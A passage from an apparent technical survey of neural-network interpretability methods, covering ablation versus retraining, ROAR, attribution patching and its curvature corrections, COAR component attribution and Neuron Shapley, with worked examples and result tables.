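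The differences between the counts are small enough that they could be due to chance, but this is only indirect evidence that the methods agree, because two methods could match visual similarity equally often and still pick out different training pictures. Similarity is also a poor standard, as Dai and Gifford emphasize. They found that in larger datasets, removing a near-identical training picture often barely changed the generated image.

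The method works because the ensemble is deliberately redundant. Each member is a complete noise estimator that trained separately, so its weights never adapted to the others. In an ordinary network, all the parts train together on all the data, and no set of parts contains everything learned from one source. However, ablating half of the ensemble's members changes how much weight the other sources have, so the generated image can change for reasons unrelated to the missing source. The ensemble also did worse than a single model when trained on only 256 handwritten digits (an FID of 6.2, compared with 4.5), although it did better with 8,192.

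### Removing pixels and retraining

Interpretability researchers had already compared frozen and retrained networks by removing parts of the input. Many methods score each pixel by its importance to a classifier's decision. One way to check the scores is to delete the highest-scoring pixels and measure how much accuracy falls. But a frozen network was not trained on images with missing pixels, so its accuracy may fall for that reason alone.

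Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced "remove and retrain", or ROAR, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. ROAR replaces the pixels that an interpretability method scores highest with an average colour in both the training and test images, then trains new networks on the altered data. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures classified 76.68% of them correctly. When a random 90% of the pixels were removed, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but networks trained on such pictures reached 63.53%. Most of the original network's loss of accuracy was therefore due to the unfamiliar inputs rather than to missing information.

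In ROAR, removing the pixels that a good importance method ranks highest should make the retrained network's accuracy fall sharply. Hooker and colleagues found that many popular methods did no better by this standard than choosing pixels at random. They acknowledged that the test evaluates a different network from the one the scores are meant to explain, and that accuracy may not fall until every copy of redundant information is removed.

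Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, argue that ROAR scores are misleading because the retrained network can learn from the pixels that ROAR leaves behind. A pixel that counts against the predicted class has a negative importance score. In a picture of a 7, for example, the pixels that could form a 1 may have negative scores. ROAR deletes the pixels with the highest scores first, so it leaves these in place. In pictures of a 1, the same pixels have positive scores, so ROAR deletes them. The retrained network can then learn that a shape like a 1 means 7.

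Retraining can make a method look much worse than random. When Cai and colleagues deleted the 90% of pixels with the highest Integrated Gradients scores from images of handwritten digits, the retrained network still reached 97.02% accuracy, compared with 78.62% after random deletion. When they kept only the highest-scoring 10%, a retrained network reached 98.99%. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring pixels were therefore each nearly sufficient on their own. High accuracy after a removal shows that a new network can use what is left, but the original network may still have relied on what was removed.

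Cai and colleagues recommend keeping the highest-scoring pixels and retraining only the network's final layer, so that the test stays closer to the original network. This also takes about a hundredth of the computation. But the scores depend on the class they explain, so the shape of the remaining region may reveal that class even if the pixels inside it do not.

The shape of the deleted region affects ROAR results too. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred the importance scores before using them to choose which pixels to delete. Blurring can't add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. With blurred scores, the deleted pixels form connected patches, which are harder to fill in from neighbouring pixels. On photographs of birds, accuracy after retraining was 62% when a random 90% of the pixels were deleted,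 but 5% when a single random rectangle of the same size was deleted.

### When ablation gives the smaller effect

Ablation can also understate the effect of retraining, because real training runs do not meet the conditions of the argument at the start of this section.

Training may fail to find good weights for the reduced network. The full network may have needed the component to train well, and the weights that remain after ablation may be better than any that a new run reaches. If a component matters only early in training, ablating it at the end understates its effect.

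A study can also measure something other than the training loss. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) studied a language model that had learned an unwanted behaviour from examples warning against it. Setting four internal features associated with the behaviour to zero had no effect, and the model still showed the behaviour 88% of the time. Fine-tuning the model with the same features held at zero reduced this to 0%. According to the paper, other features carried the behaviour when these four were missing, and only a change to the weights could remove it. However, the model was fine-tuned rather than retrained from scratch, and further training can alter a behaviour even with every feature intact, so the result does not isolate the four features' contribution.

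Ablation and retraining sometimes remove different amounts of the network. Ablating one of several interchangeable heads may have no effect, while a model retrained with a new architecture usually lacks every component of that type. The fair comparison is to ablate all of them together, as Tian did with the long-range blocks.

Finally, chance can reverse the order when both effects are small, as they appeared to be in the ultrasound audit.

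## Gradient estimates checked against exact ablation

Ablating every component of a frozen network takes one forward pass per component for each input. Gradients can estimate the effects of all these ablations at once, and researchers can check the estimates by running some of the ablations exactly.

### From activation patching to attribution patching

Activation patching runs the network on one input while setting a component's activation to its value on another. On the IOI task, a researcher might store a head's output for "Mary and John went to the store, John gave the apple to", then insert it while running the network on the version in which Mary gave the apple. The effect is the change in the logit difference. Patching is counterfactual ablation if the input that supplies the activation lacks the information under study. Researchers also patch in the opposite direction from ablation,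 inserting a value from the original sentence into the altered one to see whether it restores the behaviour.

Exact patching soon becomes impractical because each neuron must be patched separately at every token. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) counted 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. Patching them one at a time would take a forward pass for each, and a study needs many prompts.

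Write M(a) for the output measure when the component's activation is a and the network recomputes everything after it. If a′ is the replacement and δ = a′ − a, the exact effect is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, replaces the curve M with its tangent at a:

Δ ≈ g · δ

where g is the gradient of M at a. A forward pass on the first input gives every component's a, and a forward pass on the second gives every a′. One backward pass then gives every g, because it has to compute the gradient at each activation anyway. Three passes therefore estimate all 2.7 billion effects. The formula also works for other replacement values. For zero ablation, δ is simply −a, and the second forward pass is unnecessary.

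The method fails if the gradient of the output measure is zero. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, point out that this rules out the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the intact network's predictions. The divergence has its minimum at the intact network, so every estimate would be zero.

### A saturated sigmoid

Suppose that a component's activation is 4, that the replacement is 0, and that the rest of the network computes the sigmoid function σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). The output falls from 0.982 to 0.5. The estimates are:

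| Method | Change in output |
|---|---|
| Exact patching | −0.482 |
| First-order estimate | −0.071 |
| Second-order estimate | −0.207 |
| Two second-order steps | −0.439 |
| Average gradient at two points on the path | −0.484 |

The slope at 4 is only 0.0177, and multiplying it by −4 gives −0.071, about a seventh of the true change. The sigmoid is saturated, or nearly flat, at 4, so its slope there does not reflect the steep part near zero. The second derivative at 4 is −0.0170, which adds ½ × 16 × (−0.0170) = −0.136. Taking two steps works better because the derivatives can be recomputed at 2. The step from 4 to 2 contributes −0.069, and the one from 2 to 0 contributes −0.370.

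Attribution patching can also overstate an effect. Moving from 0 to 4 raises the output by 0.482, but the slope at 0 is 0.25, so the first-order estimate is 1.0. Whether the method understates or overstates an effect therefore depends on the component's starting value.

### Early checks

Syed and colleagues applied attribution patching to the connections between components. On a small model that completes Python documentation, the estimates agreed poorly with exact patching (R² = 0.27). Judging by the slope of the best-fitting line, the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. For the largest outlier, Syed and colleagues moved the activation gradually from its original value to the patched value. The output followed a curve, so extrapolating from its initial slope overestimated the total change.

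The estimates nevertheless recovered known circuits well. Syed and colleagues compared attribution patching with ACDC, an algorithm that patches connections exactly and deletes those with little effect. On two of three tasks, attribution patching came closer than ACDC to the circuits researchers had found by hand. Finding a circuit only requires the important connections to score higher than the others, so the scores can be useful even if their sizes are wrong. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits found by hand are an imperfect standard.

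In models with up to 12 billion parameters, Kramár and colleagues used attribution patching to estimate each component's effect, then patched components exactly, starting with the largest estimates. Exact patching exposes any overestimates, but a component with a large effect and a tiny estimate may rank too low to be checked. They found two common causes of such underestimates.

One was saturated attention. A head computes its attention weights by comparing a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token. Changing a single key moves its attention weight along a sigmoid, as in the example above. Kramár and colleagues therefore recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the computation after them. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

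The other problem was cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose that a component raises the output by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.8 through later components, for a total effect of 0.2. If the gradient estimates the indirect effect as −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a twentieth of the true effect. Self-repair produces opposing effects like these. Kramár and colleagues respond by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates, so a component is missed only if its effects cancel in every version. This takes an extra backward pass per layer. The method is less useful for averages over many prompts, because the cancellations tend to be specific to a prompt.

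They call the method with both repairs AtP*. It can still miss components, so they also patch random subsets of the components below the top of the ranking. If including a given component in the subset hardly changes the average effect, a statistical test can put an upper limit on that component's effect.

### Integrated gradients and relevance patching

A single gradient describes only the start of the path from a to a′. Integrated gradients addresses this by averaging the gradient over the whole path:

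Δ = ∫₀¹ g(a + tδ) · δ dt

This is exact if one component moves and the others respond normally. In practice, researchers evaluate the gradient at a limited number of points. In the sigmoid example, the gradients at 3 and 1 are enough to give an estimate of −0.484.

The exact form of integrated gradients is of little use for saving computation because each component has its own path. For each component, ten points on the path require ten forward and ten backward passes, whereas exact patching requires one forward pass. Circuit researchers usually move all the components along their paths together, which takes ten passes in each direction regardless of the number of components. But *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) points out that this measures something else, because each component's gradient then depends on how the others have changed.

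Relevance patching addresses the problem of unrepresentative gradients without following a path. It replaces gradients with propagation coefficients, according to *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026). For an activation function f, for example, the coefficient can be f(z)/z, the ratio of output to input. SiLU, which is common in recent language models, is defined as zσ(z). Its slope is zero near z = −1.28, so a gradient-based estimate of the input's effect there would be zero. Setting the input to zero changes the output by 0.28, and multiplying the ratio by the change in input gives exactly that. For replacement values other than zero, the ratio gives only an approximation.

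In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) use this ratio in a method that requires no second input. The method starts from the list of weights that produces the target token's logit and carries it backward through the network to find how much each component contributes. On the IOI task, they compared its scores with exact patching for all 1,024 heads of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The correlation was 0.80, and 14 heads were in the top 20 of both. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, mostly because about 900 heads have almost no effect, so their order is close to arbitrary.

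On a question-answering dataset with long passages, the method took 129 seconds, compared with 5,371 for activation patching. But because it explains a single logit, it misses heads that work by suppressing competing answers. When Jantsch and colleagues zeroed or kept the top-ranked components on the IOI task, their method scored 86.9 and attribution patching 84.4, but the simpler approach of ranking heads by the size of their activations did better, at 92.9.

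### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang made a more systematic study of the error in attribution patching. They start from the second-order expansion

Δ = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Here H is the Hessian of the output measure with respect to the component's activation rather than the network's weights, as in pruning. It includes the curvature of everything between the component and the output. Attribution patching keeps only the first term, and Zhang and Wang add the second.

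They compute the correction without building H. After computing g, they differentiate the number g · δ with respect to the activation to get the Hessian-vector product Hδ. The correction is half the dot product of δ and Hδ. For large changes, they divide the path into K steps and recompute both terms at each step. If the curvature changes smoothly, the bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

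The benefit depends strongly on the kind of component. In Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters, the median relative errors were, in percent:

| What is patched | Attribution patching | With one-step correction |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| Neurons, after the activation function | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Neurons, before the activation function | 35.2 | 11.7 |
| Residual stream | 45.4 | 13.6 |

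Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from curvature in the rest of the network, not at the patched component. This is clearly right for attention heads and the residual stream, where the patched value has no activation function of its own. For neurons the evidence is less convincing. Write z for a neuron's input and f(z) = a for its output. By the chain rule,

d²M/dz² = (dM/da) f″(z) + (d²M/da²) f′(z)²

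The first term is the neuron's own curvature, f″(z), weighted by how much the output depends on the neuron, dM/da. The second term comes from the rest of the network. Zhang and Wang found that the full second derivative was 2 to 66 times as large as f″(z) and almost uncorrelated with it. A correction using only f″(z) produced errors above 750%. But this correction leaves out dM/da, so its failure does not rule out the neuron's own curvature as the main source of error.

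The table suggests that the curve of the activation function is the main source of error. Kramár and colleagues note that patching a neuron before or after its activation function is the same intervention, so the exact effect is identical. The gradient estimate is much better after the function, where it no longer has to approximate the curve. Estimating effects from neurons' outputs therefore avoids most of the error without extra computation.

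### Accuracy in larger models

The median component has little effect on the output, so Zhang and Wang focused on the five components with the largest exact effects in each test. The table gives the average error for these five, as a percentage of the range of exact effects:

| Model | Task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
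| GPT-2 Small | IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M | IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Pythia-410M | Facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | IOI | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Facts | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 | 32.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | IOI | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |
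| Gemma-2-9B | Facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – |

The remaining error depends more on the task than on the size of the model. On the IOI task, five steps usually remove most of the error, but on factual recall more than 30% remains in every model. In Pythia-410M, the IOI error more than doubled with one step, because the change in activation was too large for a single expansion to approximate well.

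The errors on factual recall are hard to explain by curvature. With enough points, integrated gradients should leave no error, but on Pythia-410M's IOI task, 35 points gave an error of 18.5%, slightly worse than ten points. Some of the remaining error probably comes from something else, such as a mismatch between what the estimate changes and what the exact measurement changes.

Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small did not make attribution patching more accurate. Baroni and colleagues compared their version without LayerNorm to a fine-tuned control that kept it, patching the residual stream before each block on 480 IOI prompts. The average improvement across layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082. This is evidence against LayerNorm being the main source of error, which had been plausible because LayerNorm divides by the size of the residual stream and so hides any change that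 only makes the stream longer or shorter.

Removing LayerNorm did fix a related method, often used to estimate a head's direct effect on a logit, which holds LayerNorm's scale at its normal value. Baroni and colleagues found that this estimate was off by 49% of the average direct effect in the original model and was exact in the model without LayerNorm. The errors in attribution patching must therefore come mostly from attention or the MLPs, at least in this small model and for the residual stream, where the estimates are least accurate.

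### What the correction costs

Zhang and Wang report that correcting all the components at once takes nearly three times as long as attribution patching alone. On one GPU, the time per prompt rose from 0.4 to 1.1 seconds in GPT-2 Small and from 3.1 to 8.9 seconds in a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. For the models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, a one-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours per task. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days for a task of this size and call it infeasible, although by their count it needs no more backward passes per head than the five-step correction.

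The fast version, which corrects everything at once, has a catch. It multiplies the Hessian by the changes in all the components together and assigns each component its share. The share of component i is half of

δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + Σ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ

where the sum covers every other component j. Only the first term belongs to patching component i alone. The sum describes interactions with components that the exact intervention would leave unpatched. These can be large. On the IOI task in Qwen3-8B, Zhang, Zheng and Wang measured the combined size of a head's interactions with all the other heads, and for the median head it was 77 times the head's own curvature.

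Isolating the first term requires a separate Hessian-vector product for each component. In the same model, one such product took about as long as 15 exact patches. The comparison favours patching somewhat, because the patches ran in batches of 16 while the products ran one at a time. Even so, a correction for a single component should be compared with measuring the effect directly, which takes one forward pass and leaves no error.

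### Flagging doubtful estimates

The correction also provides a warning sign. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |g · δ|

which compares the correction with the original estimate. In the sigmoid example, R = 0.136/0.071 = 1.9, so the estimate of −0.071 deserves little trust. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, however, and only 36% of the flagged estimates were that inaccurate.

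A head in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small that detects repeated names shows how the score can help. On the IOI task, exact patching ranks it seventh, with an effect of 0.765. Attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.174 and ranks the head 27th. R is 1.32, and the corrected estimate of 0.404 moves the head up to 12th. Such changes matter mainly near the cut-off for including a head in a circuit. Across all 144 heads, the correction made almost no difference to the agreement with the exact ranking.

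A low R does not guarantee that the first-order estimate is accurate. The sigmoid's second derivative is zero at an input of 0, so R is zero for a move from 0 to 4, even though the first-order estimate is about twice the true change. Computing R already requires the one-step correction, so the score can't save that work. It is more useful for choosing which components to correct in several steps or patch exactly.

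### Learning from a few exact measurements

Guided-AP, which Zhang, Zheng and Wang introduced in October 2026, patches some components exactly and uses the results to improve the attribution patching estimates for the rest. This is possible because the errors in those estimates follow patterns. Many components have errors with the same sign on a single prompt, and attribution patching tends to produce similar errors for the same components across many prompts of the same task.

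For a single prompt, Guided-AP first sorts the components by estimated effect, divides them into eight equal groups and patches 64 components drawn evenly from the groups. It adds the median error of those 64 estimates to every estimate it does not check. It uses the rest of the budget, another 192 exact patches in the main experiments, on the components with the largest estimates.

Suppose five sampled neurons have errors of 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90. The median of 0.03 suits most neurons, while the mean of 0.20 would make most estimates worse. In tests on Gemma-2-9B, using the mean lost about 70% of the benefit on the IOI task and almost half on subject–verb agreement, but made little difference on factual completion. The sample must also represent ordinary components. Taking the median error from the components with the largest estimates instead raised the overall error in eight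 of nine settings, and nearly doubled it on Gemma's IOI task.

A fair baseline for Guided-AP is to spend the same time exactly patching the components with the largest estimates. Guided-AP had 17% less error than this baseline on Gemma's IOI task, 20% less on subject–verb agreement and 26% less on factual completion. In the larger Qwen3-32B, where it patched only 1% of the neurons in each layer, the reduction was 14% to 18%. Some of the shared error may come from rounding. When Zhang and colleagues recomputed the last stage of the exact effects at higher precision, the reductions on Gemma fell to between 10% and 23%.

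They also timed the alternatives on layers of 14,336 neurons in Gemma-2-9B. The errors below are for the IOI task, as a share of the total size of the exact effects:

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Exact patches of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| One-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Five-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169.2 |
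| Integrated gradients for 256 neurons, eight points | 1.31% | 147.1 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact patches of every neuron | 0 | 125.2 |

Correcting 256 neurons in five steps took longer than patching all 14,336 exactly. The absolute gains in accuracy are small because plain attribution patching is already quite accurate for these neurons. Whether Guided-AP saves time depends on the accuracy required and on the task. Exactly patching the neurons with the largest estimates took almost eight times as long as Guided-AP to bring the IOI error below 1%. On subject–verb agreement, 32 exact patches reached the target faster than Guided-AP. On factual completion, Guided-AP did not reach the target.

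To correct averages over many prompts, Guided-AP estimates each component's average error from earlier prompts. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads on 50 prompts, then used them to correct the average estimates for 100 new prompts without further patching. On factual completion, this reduced the error by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, although the measurements covered fewer than a fifth of the heads. Using the measured effects directly as averages, without attribution patching, gave 6 to 15 times as much error as the corrected estimates.

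The method can also make estimates worse. If a component's true average error is e and the correction is c, the correction helps only when c has the same sign as e and is less than twice its size. On the IOI task in Qwen2.5-7B, the learned corrections raised the error by 52%, probably because the researchers measured each head mainly on prompts where its estimate was large, and its error on those prompts was not typical. On subject–verb agreement, they could not establish that the averages helped.

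Calibration also takes time. Where the correction of averages helped, the projected time saved exceeded the calibration time only after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. For an analysis of 100 prompts, spending the time on exact patches was always better. Correcting estimates on a single prompt requires no earlier calibration, but the shared correction works only if most of the unmeasured errors have the same sign and similar sizes.

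### From accurate effects to circuits

Even exact measurements of the effect of ablating each component alone may not identify a working circuit. In the earlier network that adds 3, 3 and −1 and outputs "yes" if the sum is positive, deleting either 3 alone changes nothing. A search based on these measurements would leave both 3s out of the circuit, and the output would become "no". A circuit test ablates many components at once, so its result depends on interactions that single ablations don't measure.

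Zhang and Wang tested their estimates on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), which builds circuits of many sizes from the scores a method gives to connections. Recovery measures how much of the behaviour the circuits reproduce (higher is better). It can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out components that oppose the behaviour. Deviation measures how far the circuits depart from the full model (lower is better). In this test, integrated gradients moves all the components together, while the five-step correction treats each connection separately.

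| Model and task | Recovery: attribution patching | Recovery: integrated gradients | Recovery: five-step correction | Deviation: attribution patching | Deviation: integrated gradients | Deviation: five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 1.19 | 1.83 | 2.24 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, IOI | 0.27 | 1.64 | 1.76 | 0.041 | 0.019 | 0.018 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.86 | 1.15 | 1.33 | 0.086 | 0.070 | 0.027 |
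| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 1.28 | 3.29 | 2.15 | 0.045 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 1.47 | 1.58 | 1.97 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.051 |
| Gemma-2-2B, science questions | 1.43 | 1.60 | 1.94 | 0.037 | 0.043 | 0.017 |

The five-step correction did best on both measures in five of the six settings, so more accurate estimates of isolated effects tend to produce better circuits. The exception is Gemma's IOI circuit, where plain attribution patching had the lowest deviation and integrated gradients had the highest recovery, although both estimate isolated effects less accurately than the correction does.

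### Flaws that no correction can remove

All these methods estimate the effect of a particular intervention, so even a perfect estimate would reproduce whatever is misleading about that intervention. If zero ablation destroys a constant that later layers need, an accurate estimate of its effect will exaggerate the component's importance as much as zero ablation itself does. If a component has the same activation on both inputs of a matched pair, δ is zero and the estimate misses the component, as exact patching does.

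The accuracy of the estimates also depends on the kind of ablation, since this determines how far the activation moves. For GPT-2 Small on the IOI task, Zhang and Wang found that attribution patching had a median error of 4.9% when estimating the effects of resample ablation, but 13.2% for zero ablation. Accurate estimates for one kind of ablation are therefore weak evidence that estimates for another kind will be accurate.

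Better derivatives also cannot reveal a perfectly dormant backup, because its gradient, curvature and exact effect are all zero. Every method in the tables above would give the backup an effect of zero, which is correct for the intervention that method estimates.

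## Predicting the effect of removing many components at once

Pruning, editing and circuit tests all remove many components together. Adding up the effects of removing each component alone can give the wrong prediction for the combined effect, even in a tiny network. Suppose two components each output 1, and the network returns the larger of the two values, or 0 if both are missing. Removing either component alone doesn't change the network's output, because the other still supplies the 1. The individual effects therefore add up to 0, but removing both components lowers the output by 1.

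The leave-one-out effect of a component is the change in output when only that component is ablated. Both leave-one-out effects are 0 here, so their sum wrongly predicts that removing both components does not change the output.

To compute Shapley values, which come from game theory, we start from an empty network, add the components in every possible order, and average each component's effect on the output. The component added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of ½. The two values add up to 1, which is how much the output falls when we remove both, but they predict that removing one lowers the output by ½, when it actually has no effect.

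A third option is to fit scores to the measured outputs. Let zᵢ be 1 if component i remains and 0 if it is ablated. Fitting b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ to all four combinations by least squares gives b = ¼ and w₁ = w₂ = ½. The predicted outputs are:

| Components removed | True output | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

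The regression is wrong on every row, by at most ¼. No method that gives each component a single score can get every row right, because both scores would have to be 0 and also add up to 1. The exact formula is z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂, where the last term is an interaction between the components.

### Fitting scores to random ablations

A component attribution is a set of scores, one per component, whose sum predicts the output after any chosen subset is ablated. Shah and colleagues estimate the scores with a method called COAR, short for component attribution via regression. For a single image, it has four steps:

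1. Choose an output to predict. For a classifier this is the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. It is positive when the network is right.
2. Pick a random subset with a fixed share of the components, set their weights to zero, run the network on the image and record the margin.
3. Repeat this with thousands of other random subsets.
4. Use linear regression to find the constant b and the scores wᵢ that best fit the recorded margins, where

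predicted margin = b + the sum of wᵢ over the components that remain

Every image gets its own scores, because a filter may matter for one picture and not for another. One ablated network can process all the images, however, so more images do not require more subsets. Shah and colleagues used these settings:

| Network | Data | Components | Share ablated | Subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 (small images) | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 |
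| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 |
| Vision transformer | ImageNet | 82,944 matrix rows | 5% | 200,000 |
| GPT-2 | Simple stories | 64,512 matrix rows | 2.5% | 200,000 |
| Phi-2 | Yes-or-no questions | 55,552 blocks of ten rows | 2.5% | 100,000 |

The scores were tested on new random subsets of components by calculating the correlation between predicted and actual outputs for each example, then averaging over examples. On ResNet-50, with 5% of the filters ablated, the average correlation was 0.65 for COAR and 0.34 for leave-one-out effects. Gradient-based scores did worse than both. COAR's average was 0.74 on ResNet-18, 0.85 on GPT-2 and 0.66 on Phi-2.

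COAR used 4.4 times as many runs on ResNet-50 as the 22,720 that leave-one-out needs. It still did better with a fifth of its runs, which is fewer than leave-one-out takes, so the extra runs do not explain its advantage. Each COAR run ablates 1,136 filters at once and so gives information about all of them. It also measures their effects in networks with many filters removed, the kind of network whose output the scores are used to predict.

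A correlation of 0.65 means that the predictions account for about 42% of the variation between subsets. Correlation also does not measure whether the predictions are the right size. In the example with two components, every prediction from the regression is wrong, but the predictions still have a correlation of 0.82 with the true outputs.

The predictions get worse as the subsets grow beyond the size used for fitting. On ResNet-18, the correlation fell from 0.74 with 10% of the filters ablated to 0.70 with 12.5% and 0.68 with 15%. The decline is gentle, but a circuit test may ablate more than 90% of a network, far outside this range. Shah and colleagues take the decline as a sign that a sum of separate scores may be too simple.

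### How much to ablate in each run

If each run ablates very few components, the output barely changes, and any noise in the measurement can hide the effect. Noise may come from rounding, or from measuring accuracy on a small set of questions. If it has a standard deviation of s in each run, the standard error of a score is roughly

s / √(mα(1 − α))

where m is the number of runs and α is the share of components ablated. Reaching the same precision takes about 25 times as many runs at α = 1% as at α = 50%, and about five times as many at 5%.

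If a run ablates so many components that the network is only guessing, removing one more changes nothing, so the run provides little information about any component's role in the working network. Shah and colleagues therefore checked how far accuracy fell when they ablated different shares of the components, and whether the outputs still correlated with those of the intact network. Ablating 15% of the components greatly reduced the accuracy of the ResNets but not that of the vision transformer, so the best share to ablate depends on the architecture.

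The share also changes what the scores mean. Suppose each run ablates each component independently with probability α, and consider the two redundant components again. The output is 1 whenever the first is present, but when the first is ablated, the output is 1 only if the second remains, which happens with probability 1 − α. The regression therefore gives each component a score of α, the average difference between the two cases.

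At α = 50%, both scores are ½, as before. At α = 5%, they are only 0.05, so the regression predicts that removing both components has an effect of 0.1 instead of 1. As α approaches zero, the scores approach the leave-one-out effects. The error at α = 5% would barely show up in a test on random subsets, because only one subset in 400 lacks both components. But someone who used the scores to choose what to delete could easily delete both.

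The scores are therefore best fitted on subsets about as large as the ones to be predicted. When Shah and colleagues fitted ResNet-50's scores at both 5% and 10%, the 5% scores were better at predicting small subsets and the 10% scores at predicting large ones.

Scores can predict the effects of changing larger subsets if the intervention is milder. On ResNet-18, Shah and colleagues also tried halving the activations of the chosen filters instead of zeroing them. The average correlation between predicted and actual effects was then above 0.75 for most subset sizes from 1% to 40% of the filters. The scores from halving also predicted the effects of zeroing filters, so the two interventions seem to change this network's output in similar ways.

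### Using the scores to edit a classifier

To change a network's behaviour on some target images while leaving the rest alone, Shah and colleagues calculate COAR scores for a few target images and a few reference images. They then give each component the statistic

τ = (μₜ − μᵣ) / √(σₜ²/nₜ + σᵣ²/nᵣ)

where μ, σ² and n are the average score, its variance and the number of images, for the target (t) and reference (r) sets. A high τ means that the component supports the right answer more on the target images than elsewhere. Ablating the components with the highest τ should therefore harm performance on the target images, and ablating those with the lowest should improve it.

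In one test, they made ResNet-50 forget the class "chain-link fence", using ten images of fences and 50 random ones. Ablating eight of the 22,720 filters reduced accuracy on fences from 66% to 20% and left overall accuracy intact.

They also tried to correct a bias. In the Waterbirds dataset, most training pictures of waterbirds have water in the background, and most landbird pictures have land. A ResNet-50 fine-tuned on it was right 87% of the time overall but only 64% on its worst group, waterbirds on land. Ablating 210 filters raised the worst group's accuracy to 83% without lowering overall accuracy. They chose the filters using only ten images from the worst group and ten from the others, but they decided how many to ablate by tracking the worst group's accuracy on a separate validation set, so the method needed more labelled images than these 20.

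Both edits are good evidence that the scores can find components that matter much more for some images than for others. They are weaker evidence that the scores predict the size of an effect, because an edit only requires ranking the components roughly correctly.

### Why the scores do not apply to retrained networks

Shah and colleagues warn that ablation is not removal, and this applies to COAR too. COAR's scores predict the output of an ablated network. They do not predict the output of a network trained without the component. For Tian's DNA network, even perfect scores would predict the large loss from ablating the long-range blocks, not the small loss from training without them.

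The regression would work just as well on retrained networks, but repeating COAR's ResNet-18 experiment that way would take 50,000 training runs. Researchers have trained more networks than that, but to study training data instead of components. One project trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of 50,000 images, to learn how each image affects a prediction. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reuses that project's results.

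### Shapley values for filters

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, use Shapley values to measure how much each filter contributes to a network's overall performance. Let V(S) be the accuracy when only the filters in S are active. They mean-ablate the other filters and do not retrain or fine-tune, because doing that for every subset would take too much computation. The value of filter i is

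φᵢ = average over all orderings of [V(Sᵢ ∪ {i}) − V(Sᵢ)]

where Sᵢ is the set of filters that come before i in the ordering. This is the only way to divide the total performance among the filters that satisfies three conditions. A filter that never changes the performance has a value of zero, two interchangeable filters have equal values, and the values for a sum of two performance measures are the sums of the separate values.

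Shapley values give equal weight to every subset size, from almost nothing ablated to almost everything. A regression over all possible subsets mostly reflects those with about half of the components, because there are more of them. The two methods give the same scores for two redundant components but different scores for three. Each of the three has a Shapley value of ⅓, because it comes first in a third of the orderings. Its regression score is ¼, the probability that both of the others are missing.

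Inception-v3, the larger of the two image classifiers that Ghorbani and Zou studied, has 17,216 filters and so 2 to the power 17,216 subsets. They therefore sample random orderings. Going through one ordering and removing a filter at each step yields one sample for every filter, but it takes thousands of evaluations. Two shortcuts reduce the work:

- Once the accuracy falls below a threshold, they stop and count the remaining filters' contributions as zero. This makes the computation almost ten times faster.
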